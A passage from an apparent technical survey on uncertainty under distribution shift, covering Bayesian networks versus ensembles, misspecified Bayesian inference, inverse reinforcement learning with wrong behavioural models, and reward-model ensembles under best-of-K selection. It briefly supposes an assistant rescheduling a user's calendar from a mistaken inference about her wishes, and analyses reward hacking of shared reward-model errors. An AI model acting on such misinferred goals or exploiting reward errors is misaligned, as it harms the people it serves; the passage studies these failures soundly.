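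The follow-up on dead pixels used smaller networks and compared Bayesian ones with two baselines, a single best-fit network and an ensemble of ten. When the networks were convolutional, the ensemble consistently beat the Bayesian networks on corrupted digits. Under added brightness or fog, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks were nearly 20 points behind both baselines.

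Izmailov and colleagues also tried a cheaper Bayesian approximation on the digits, with a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron:

| Test images | Best-fit network | Careful Bayesian sampling | Cheaper approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
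| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The method that takes less compute approximates the posterior less well than the more careful one, but it gave better predictions under shift and was at least as accurate on every corruption in the table. It fits a separate normal distribution to each weight, so it can't represent a case where the sum of two weights is well known but their difference isn't. To keep the distribution of the sum narrow, it has to narrow the distributions of both weights, which happens to remove most of the random signal.

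The sampling may have been incomplete. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the CIFAR-10 samples, which came from three separate runs, and found that accuracy on certain corruptions differed by up to 8% between runs. The runs should have agreed if each had explored the whole posterior. But this difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap, and the lemma doesn't depend on sampling. Izmailov and colleagues found that the spread of the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the digits hardly vary.

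On the heavily corrupted photographs, the Bayesian networks' probabilities, as well as their accuracy, were much worse than the ensemble's. This weakens the defence that lower accuracy is acceptable as long as the networks become less confident, since their job is to report uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a good method shouldn't report near-total ignorance about an image that people still recognise easily.

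The hypothesis set contained a good solution, since the best-fit network is one setting of the same weights. The failure therefore comes from a poor prior where the data provide no information, rather than from hypothesis misspecification. The posterior doesn't concentrate enough, and more digits with black borders wouldn't change that.

The same weakness can appear without distribution shift when data are scarce, because many directions in a small sample happen to be constant. After training on 50 digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% on ordinary test images, while the best-fit network scored 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90%.

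### Priors fitted to the inputs

Changing the shape of the prior, for example to one with heavier tails, did not close the gap. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior around the cause of the problem. For the weights of the first layer they use

$$p(w) = N(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs varied a lot and very narrow where they didn't vary. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the weight on a dead pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a noisy value of 3 adds a signal of about 0.03 instead of 3.

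With the new prior, the convolutional network's accuracy on digits under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, and in the other two set-ups the Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles. But the prior hardly improved results under brightness or fog. Those corruptions raise the average value of the pixels, and if every pixel rises by $c$, the output of a convolutional filter shifts by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A second prior, which pulls that sum towards zero, largely fixed the problem under brightness and fog but did not help under Gaussian noise.

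Neither prior solves distribution shift in general. Each encodes a belief about which changes are irrelevant, which the researchers formed by studying the corruptions that had caused trouble. The covariance prior in effect treats whatever stayed constant in training as irrelevant, so it would also suppress the warning light. It did not help in a test where ten pixels indicated the correct digit during training but not afterwards. Those pixels had varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

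### Why ensembles did better

Each member of an ensemble is close to a best-fit network, so each gives a dead pixel a weight near zero. This explains why the ensemble is accurate under noise, but also why its members hardly disagree when the pixel comes on. If the pixel carried important information, all the members would miss it.

How much an ensemble's members differ depends on the type of network as well as the task. In the test with the ten revealing pixels, an ensemble of convolutional networks scored 73.0% against 48.6% for a single one, so its members must have made quite different mistakes. With fully connected networks, averaging ten raised the score only from 88.70% to 88.73%, probably because most of their mistakes were the same.

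Much of the good reputation of ensembles under shift comes from an older benchmark. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several methods that need less computation, using images, text and advertising clicks. It measured accuracy and calibration (whether, for instance, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right). Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't give the same gain, so the advantage came from averaging and not just from size.

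Even so, calibration got worse for every method, including ensembles, as the shift increased. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the common practice of adjusting a network's confidence on held-out data until it matches the network's accuracy. This worked well on data like the training data but poorly under stronger shifts. On the advertising data, the adjusted network did worse under shift than the unadjusted one.

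The benchmark is old for the field. Its text classifier had a layer of only 32 units, so the ranking may not carry over to language models. The benchmark's shifts came from fixed lists of distortions, whereas many deployed systems influence which data they receive next.

### An ensemble misled by its own planner

In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in simulation. Four unmanned boats map an oil spill by measuring the pollution at points along their routes. A model reconstructs the whole map from these measurements and estimates its uncertainty at each point. A planner then sends the boats where the uncertainty is high, and the cycle repeats.

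The system's uncertainty estimates changed its input distribution. The training data came from boats on random routes, and in the median training example, 22% of the measured cells lay on the spill. During missions, the fleets guided by neural networks made 49% to 82% of their measurements there, because the estimated uncertainty was higher on the spill than on open water.

The table gives the root-mean-square error on unmeasured cells, on a scale where 0 is clean water and 1 is full coverage by oil, for a planner that looks several moves ahead. The ensemble had five members. Like the Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales, the evidential network is a single network that outputs the parameters of a distribution over answers. The Gaussian process, a statistical method, estimates each point from nearby measurements.

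| Travel budget per boat | Ensemble | Evidential network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.110 |
| 150 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 300 (different spills) | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.054 |

More data improved the other two methods but made the ensemble worse. On cells that the boats had already measured, the ensemble's error rose to as much as 0.54 with one of the planners, while its average uncertainty fell. The evidential network reconstructed the map well from the same measurements, so the boats' routes did not cause the ensemble's failure.

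To find out why the ensemble did worse, Casado-Pérez and colleagues kept the boats' routes but swapped in a different spill, so that fewer of the measurements landed on oil. For the fleet that the ensemble had guided, the share of measurements on the spill fell from 56% to 41%, and the amount by which the ensemble's error exceeded the evidential network's fell from 0.116 to 0.064. The number of measurements was the same, so their concentration on the spill caused much of the failure. The same test gave no significant improvement for one fleet with a simpler planner.

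The study covers one simulated task and one ensemble size, so it doesn't show how common this failure is or whether evidential networks handle shift well in general. Their split between noise and model uncertainty is also a heuristic. The finding is still worrying for anyone who treats falling uncertainty as a sign of progress. On unmeasured cells, the ensemble's uncertainty still ranked the errors fairly well, even though the amounts were badly wrong. A planner that needs only a ranking can still use these estimates, but a rule such as "stop when the uncertainty is below 0.05" requires accurate amounts.

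Giving an ensemble's members different information can stop them from failing together. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) trains each member of a robot controller on a different random subset of the sensors, so a broken sensor affects only some members. The controller combines the members' proposed actions and gives more weight to confident ones, meaning those with lower variance. If one member proposes an action of 1 with variance 0.1 and another proposes 5 with variance 0.9, the combined action is $1 + \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9}(5 - 1) = 1.4$. The method then trains each member towards the combined action while the robot runs.

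In simulated control tasks, these ensembles recovered close to their original performance after a sensor shifted. Ensembles whose members all received input from every sensor could not recover, and hiding sensors wasn't enough without the further training. The method works only if some members are unaffected by the shift and the affected ones output a high variance. If a change made most members wrong but left their variance low, they would pull the rest towards the wrong action.

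### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Distance-aware methods don't wait for models to disagree. They raise the uncertainty directly as an input gets farther from the training data. The Gaussian process in the oil-spill study is a standard example. It assumes that the values at two points are strongly related when the points are close, and that the relation fades over a distance $\ell$ called the correlation length. After one measurement, ignoring noise, the variance at a distance $d$ from it is

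$$\sigma^2(d) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance before any measurement. At half a correlation length the variance is 22% of its original value, at one length 63%, and at two lengths 98%. Far from the data, the method returns to its prior, which is the behaviour that many people hope for from a Bayesian neural network.

The remaining variance depends heavily on the correlation length $\ell$. For a point 20 metres from the measurement, a correlation length of 10 metres leaves 98% of the variance, and one of 100 metres leaves only 4%. Engineers usually estimate $\ell$ from existing data, but a length that fits the old region may be wrong in a new one. The formula also contains no measured value, so a surprising reading reduces the uncertainty as much as an expected one, except that in the full method the measurements influence the estimate of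 $\ell$.

This is a problem for an oil spill, where pollution changes abruptly at the edge of the slick and hardly at all over open water, so no single correlation length fits both. The Gaussian process in the study had about the right amount of uncertainty overall, but it was the worst of the four methods at showing where its errors were. The fleets it guided spread out over unvisited water and made only 24% to 52% of their measurements on the spill. But its error kept falling as data came in, and with the largest budget it was well below the ensemble's.

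Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how different two images are, since moving a digit slightly can change many pixels without changing which digit it is. Researchers therefore often measure distance between the internal features that a trained network computes. The Mahalanobis distance, a popular version, divides each difference by the standard deviation of the training data in that direction, so a difference of 1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1.

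Izmailov and colleagues compared a distance-based detector of this kind with their Bayesian network and an ensemble. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the detector scored 0.991, the Bayesian network 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. With photographs of other kinds of objects, the scores were 0.882, 0.857 and 0.853. The detector scored highest both times, but its advantage was much smaller on the photographs, which look more like the training images. The detector also doesn't help determine the right answer for an unfamiliar input.

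Distances between features can fail to register changes in inputs like the dead pixel. If the network gives an input a weight of zero, changing that input doesn't change the features, so the measured distance between the original and the changed version is zero. A detector built on the best-fit network would therefore miss the warning light, just as the network does. Text poses a related difficulty, because "take these pills with food" and "do not take these pills with food" have similar wording but opposite meanings.

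The moved coin in CoinRun would be hard to detect for the same reason. Training levels differ in layout, and a level with the coin in a new place may be no farther from them than they are from each other. To single out that level, a distance measure would have to give special weight to the coin's position.

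## Bayesian inference when the true explanation is not among the hypotheses

In the dead-pixel experiments, the Bayesian networks did badly because their posterior was too wide. A posterior can also become too narrow when every hypothesis under consideration is false. It may concentrate on one false hypothesis, and more data of the same kind then increase the reasoner's confidence in it.

### How a posterior settles on a falsehood

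Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 40% by $0.4/0.7 = 4/7$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.6/0.3 = 2$. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by $8/7$. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds are $(8/7)^{100}$, or about 630,000 to 1, in favour of the 40% hypothesis, even though it is false.

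Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates in a limited set of hypotheses as the data grow. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, a connection Berk noted. As in the penalty on policies, the divergence is the average of a log ratio, here $\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y \mid h)}$ over outcomes $y$ drawn from the true probabilities $p^*$.

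For the fair coin, the divergence in nats (units based on natural logarithms) is $0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020$ for the 40% hypothesis and about 0.087 for the 70% one. The log-odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis grow by the difference, about 0.067, on an average toss. Over 200 tosses this comes to about 13.4, which gives the same odds as before.

The next table shows the reasoner's predictions when exactly half the tosses are heads. The spread is the standard deviation of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

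| Tosses | Posterior probability of the 40% hypothesis | Predicted chance of heads | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 98% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 99.9998% | 0.40 | 0.0004 |

The prediction is better after 20 tosses than after 200. A mixture with two thirds of the weight on 40% and one third on 70% would predict exactly 50%, but Bayesian updating shifts the weights past that mixture because it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

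An ensemble drawn from the final posterior would agree with itself almost perfectly. If it had five members, the chance that even one of them used the 70% hypothesis would be about 1 in 130,000. The other members would all predict 0.40, so their whole error would be shared error. Pessimism wouldn't help, since subtracting a spread of 0.0004 changes almost nothing. A gambler who trusted the ensemble would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, although the ticket is worth 50. (Some methods avoid this false confidence by keeping a whole set of probability distributions instead of one posterior.)

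By chance, a fair coin gives at least 111 heads in 200 tosses in about 7% of runs, and the reasoner then favours the 70% hypothesis, which is even further from the truth. Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses are equally near the truth. If the reasoner's hypotheses were 40% and 60%, heads and tails would shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the log-odds would follow a random walk. After 1,000 tosses, one standard deviation of the walk corresponds to odds of about 370,000 to 1. The reasoner could therefore be nearly certain of one false hypothesis and, much later, nearly certain of the other.

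A reasoner could notice the problem by comparing the 40% hypothesis's prediction with the data. The hypothesis predicts 80 heads in 200 tosses, give or take 7, so 100 heads would be very unlikely if it were true. The posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. If the reasoner thought of the fair coin, including it as a hypothesis would fix the problem. Even with a prior probability of one in a million, it would on average have overtaken the 40% hypothesis after about 640 tosses.

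A richer set of hypotheses can still exclude the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) considers sets so large that no finite list of numbers can describe their members. Even with sets this large, the posterior can't converge to the truth if the truth lies at some distance from every hypothesis the prior allows.

### Weakening the evidence

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem where a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false takes a very long time to settle on the best of them and might never do so, even though Berk's result might suggest that they eventually will.

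A fair coin toss determines how each data point $(x, y)$ is generated. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner fits polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false because half the points have no noise. But the correct curve, the flat line $y = 0$, is among the hypotheses. With the right overall noise level, it has the smallest KL divergence from the truth of any hypothesis, and the prior gives it substantial weight.

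After 100 points, the Bayesian average was nevertheless a wiggly curve that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the roughly 50 points at exactly $(0, 0)$, which lay on the correct line, the same method did very well.

Bayes' rule favours the complicated models because their average forecast can give the data a higher probability than the flat line does. No single hypothesis allows the noise to vary with $x$, but averaging many wiggly curves that all pass close to $(0,0)$ and disagree elsewhere gives a forecast that, like the data, is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. However, the resulting predictions of $y$ itself are worse.

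Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments used many independent inputs instead of powers of one input, and only four of the inputs affected $y$. Adding inputs did no harm when the noise assumption was correct. When it was wrong, standard Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover if the number of inputs had no limit, though their paper doesn't prove this. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such a failure occurs in a more artificial problem. The known theorems that guarantee convergence to the nearest hypothesis need stronger conditions when all the hypotheses are false than when one of them is true.

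The proposed remedy is to weaken the likelihood, which is the part of Bayes' rule that carries the evidence. A tempered posterior raises it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\eta(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)^{\eta}\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(D \mid h')^{\eta}\, p(h')}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and setting $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. In the coin example, $\eta = 0.1$ makes 200 tosses count as 20, so the odds in favour of 40% are only 3.8 to 1.

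Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which works through the data in order for each of several candidate values. At each step it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points and scores the prediction of the next one. It scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. If a set of curves predicts well only when their forecasts are averaged, it gets a poor score, and the algorithm chooses a smaller $\eta$. The more obvious score, the log probability that the averaged forecast gives to the next point, tends to select values near 1 and doesn't fix the problem.

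In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose a model by its accuracy on held-out data, also had serious problems here. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same trouble.

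Tempering can make a posterior settle on the best available hypothesis when it otherwise wouldn't, but it can't add a better hypothesis. In the coin example, the best available hypothesis is 40%, and SafeBayes would tend to leave $\eta$ at 1 because giving more weight to 40% improves the average score. A smaller fixed $\eta$ would only delay the false certainty. Tempering doesn't help with the dead pixels either, because raising a likelihood to a power can't make it depend on a weight it didn't already depend on. If raters favour a confident tone, a tempered learner would reach the same wrong conclusion as an ordinary one, only more slowly.

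### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The coin's outcomes are visible, so a careful statistician can discover that the hypotheses are wrong. This is much harder when the unknown is what somebody wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward from what the person does. In its Bayesian form, the learner observes actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$ and computes

$$p(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto p(R) \prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

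where $\pi_R$ is the policy that the learner expects from a person whose reward is $R$. The rule that links each reward to a policy is called the behavioural model. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q_R(s, a)}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The person nearly always takes the best action when $\beta$ is large and chooses at random when $\beta = 0$. With only two actions, the choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta Q_R$ as the score, so reward models trained on comparisons also rely on a simple behavioural model.

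In a forum essay on inferring human values, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner can predict behaviour well without having found the right reward. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if a few of its details are wrong, it may be less accurate than the first.

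Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Somebody who studies for an exam works differently from somebody who reads for pleasure, and a model that includes the exam should predict those details better. But they offer a counterexample from linguistics. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that learners might prioritise accuracy on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

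The main example is procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a small amount that grows the longer she waits. A rational person in her position would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

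Steinhardt and Evans gave these observations to a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the learner was very confident that finishing the task was worth less to Alice than the effort of doing it. An assistant that had reached this conclusion and had access to her calendar might have filled the last three days with something else.

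When Alice finally worked, the learner's estimate of $R$ returned almost to where it had started. If she made few mistakes, caring little would not explain why she worked on day nine, and caring a lot would not explain why she waited eight days. The learner therefore inferred that her choices were mostly noise, and noisy choices carry little information about what she wants. This resembles tempering, since a lower $\beta$ weakens the evidence in much the same way as a lower $\eta$. The lower $\beta$ removed the learner's false confidence, but too late to help during the six days.

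A second learner did better because it allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give much more weight to immediate outcomes than to slightly later ones. Suppose that Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$, that finishing is worth 4 to her, and that the benefit comes two days after the work. Working today is then worth $-1 + 4/3 \approx 0.33$ and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5$. She prefers tomorrow, and the same calculation gives the same answer the next morning. On the last day she can't postpone the work, so she compares 0.33 with 0 for never doing it, and does the work. The second learner considered this possibility and never became confident that Alice didn't care.

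False beliefs and forgetting cause similar mistakes when a learner assumes that people know everything relevant. The learner will infer that somebody who walks to a café without knowing it has closed wanted a walk, and it may infer that somebody who keeps forgetting a password likes resetting it.

### Several rewards behind the same behaviour

Even with a perfect model of human behaviour, a learner may not find the reward, because several rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour and no amount of data will distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a separate obstacle from a wrong model of the human.

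One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, a person gains an extra $10\gamma$ for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is $10\gamma$, so it cancels the gain and the person has no reason to behave differently.

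This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes. Given unlimited data and a correct Boltzmann model, the learner finds a reward that ranks all policies correctly for that environment. Observing only perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less, because two rewards can share a best policy but rank the rest differently.

The ambiguity can become harmful under distribution shift. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in a grid world with a slippery floor, where somebody who steps right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to each of these landings. Another assigns −1 to landing straight to the right and 2 to each diagonal, which averages $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$. Both assign the negatives of these values to the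 matching landings on the left, and 0 to moves straight up or down. The two reward functions lead to identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where each step goes in the intended direction, a robot with the first would walk right and a robot with the second would walk left.

The ambiguity is worse when the learner must also work out how people's behaviour depends on their rewards. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest combination of a reward and a behavioural model that fits the data doesn't solve this, because some degenerate combinations are always about as simple as any other. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. In another, the person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and wants to do anything else. Any combination that reproduces the behaviour must contain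 at least as much information as the behaviour. The degenerate ones contain only slightly more, so the true combination can't be much simpler and will often be more complicated.

### A wrong model of the human

The second obstacle would remain even if only one reward could produce each policy. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the behavioural model can be before the learned reward becomes seriously wrong. Let $f(R)$ be the policy the learner expects from a person with reward $R$, and $g(R)$ the policy that person actually follows. Let $d(R_1, R_2)$ measure the distance between two rewards. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. When $d$ is small, a system that optimises one reward loses at most a little of the other.

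In Skalse and Abate's definition, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1, R_2) \leq \epsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1, R_2) \leq \epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition is the main one. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward $R_1$ that explains the behaviour under its own model, and the condition requires $R_1$ to be close to the true reward $R_2$ in every possible case. The second condition requires the same when the learner's model is right, and the third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.

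The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses a stricter test, in which the learned reward must have exactly the right best policies or ordering of all policies. The first three rows below come from that paper, and the other two come from the later work that uses distances.

| What the learner has wrong | What it can still guarantee |
|---|---|
| The noise level $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model | The right ordering of all policies |
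| The form of the noise, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The right best policies |
| Anything at all, for a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour | Not even the right best policies |
| The discount factor or the way the environment responds to actions, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The observed behaviour, by an arbitrarily small amount | No distance below 1 |

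The first two rows favour the Boltzmann model. The last row covers every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. The simplest reason for the last result is that a person with very weak preferences behaves almost at random. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ express opposite preferences but produce nearly the same policy, so a tiny error in the observed policy can turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate don't find that case very worrying, since such weak preferences are unlikely. But the theorem still holds when all the rewards have a fixed size, because a reward can be large while nearly all of it cancels out, as in potential shaping.

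The same cancellation explains the result about discounting. Suppose a person can reach a goal directly or by a detour that lowers their total reward by 5. The person's discount factor is 0.96, but the learner assumes 0.95. A reward function that gives $-955$ for entering the detour and $+1000$ for leaving it one step later predicts the person's choices perfectly, because the learner values the detour at $-955 + 0.95 \times 1000 = -5$. A system that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would value the detour at $-955 + 0.96 \times 1000 = +5$ and take it every time, so the error of 0.01 reverses the order of the two routes.

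### Better models of people, and the worst case

One response is to build more realistic behavioural models. The model with hyperbolic discounting did much better on Alice's choices than the rational one, and other researchers have added attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate, so even partial improvements can help. But a designer has to know which biases matter for the behaviour being modelled, and a complete model of human choice would require answers to many of the main questions of psychology.

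Another reply is to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot infer both this model and the reward from one stream of behaviour if simplicity is its only guide. Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. A learner could in principle learn people's biases by first watching them pursue goals it already knows, but it would then have to assume that they show the same biases when it does not know their goals. Other evidence, such as a reward written by the designers, could also narrow the possibilities, though the learner would need a model of how people write rewards.

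The objection that worst-case theorems overstate ordinary error is strong. A single bad pair of rewards violates the definition, even if nearly all other pairs cause no trouble. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ordering of policies. Their later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed, but not that large errors are common. In the detour example, the learner could equally well have chosen the true reward, which gives a penalty of 5 for the detour and nothing afterwards. The order of the routes changes only if the cancelling reward exceeds $5/0.01 = 500$, a hundred times the true penalty. Any prior that favours small or simple rewards would make the learner unlikely to choose such a reward.

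Designers could also exclude the strange rewards, but then they must be sure that they haven't excluded the true one. With either approach, the protection comes from the prior and not from the data, so it is only as good as the designers' idea of what people's rewards look like. Alice's case shows that serious errors don't require strange rewards. The learner used an ordinary noise model and had only one number to estimate, and six days of accurate observations were enough to mislead it.

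## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons rarely try to compute a full posterior over rewards. Instead, they often train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that if one model scores a response too highly, the others won't. How well this works depends on how much of their error the models share.

### Shared and individual error

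Suppose an ensemble has $J$ reward models whose scores are on a common scale. Model $j$ gives a response its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$, which has mean zero and variance $s^2$ over the responses in question. If the errors of any two models have the same positive correlation $\rho$, each error can be split into two independent parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(c) = \rho s^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_j) = (1-\rho)s^2$$

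The shared error $c$ is the same for every model, and the individual errors $u_j$ are independent of each other. Averaging the scores divides the variance of the individual part by $J$ but leaves the shared part as it was. The error of the mean, $\bar e$, therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{J} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

The usual measure of disagreement, $D$, is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both the true quality and the shared error, so only the individual errors contribute:

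$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

With five models, $s^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the variance of the mean is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$ and the expected disagreement is $0.4 \times 4/5 = 0.32$. An average of $1/0.68 \approx 1.5$ independent models would have the same variance. Adding more models to the ensemble never reduces the variance below 0.6.

| Members | Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
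|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The variance and the disagreement add up to $s^2$ in every row. So among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members' predictions differ most has the most accurate mean. Using the disagreement as an estimate of the ensemble's error is therefore most wrong when the models are most alike. In the bottom row, the disagreement is 0.08 but the variance is 0.92.

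*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) presents these formulas, though survey statisticians have long used the first. In a test with four real evaluators, the effective number was about 1.5.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Averaging the models' scores doesn't remove the error they share, so it would be useful to measure that error directly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't be done from the scores alone. If $h$ is any function of the response that averages zero over the responses in question, then replacing the true quality $q$ by $q + h$ and every model's error $e_j$ by $e_j - h$ changes the true quality and the shared error but leaves every score the same. Anything computed from the scores therefore also stays the same.

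Suppose that half the responses to a prompt are lists and half are plain paragraphs, and that all five models give every list a 3 and every paragraph a 2. Those scores may match the true qualities, but the true qualities could also be 2 for lists and 3 for paragraphs, with every model overrating lists by a point and underrating paragraphs by a point. The disagreement between the models is zero in both cases, but a chatbot should learn to write lists only in the first.

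When five reward models agree, their scores may reflect quality or an error they share. Adding a sixth model that agrees, or combining the scores more cleverly, wouldn't show which. Raters who favour a confident tone create a similar problem, because their comparisons determine only the sum of quality and the bias towards that tone. To separate quality from shared error, engineers need either a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what the shared errors look like.

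### How far a search can inflate the score

When best-of-$K$ selection picks the response with the highest mean score out of $K$, the optimizer's curse makes that score too high on average. Afrin and Shihab bound the overstatement, which is the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality. They assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\bar e}] \leq e^{t^2 v/2}$ for every number $t$. Then

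$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \leq \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant amount by which the ensemble overrates all responses to the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice.

The proof is short. The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, and for any positive $t$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \leq \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_k}\big] \leq \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

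The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives the bound. A similar argument shows that, on average, the chosen response is worse than the best of the $K$ candidates by at most twice this bound.

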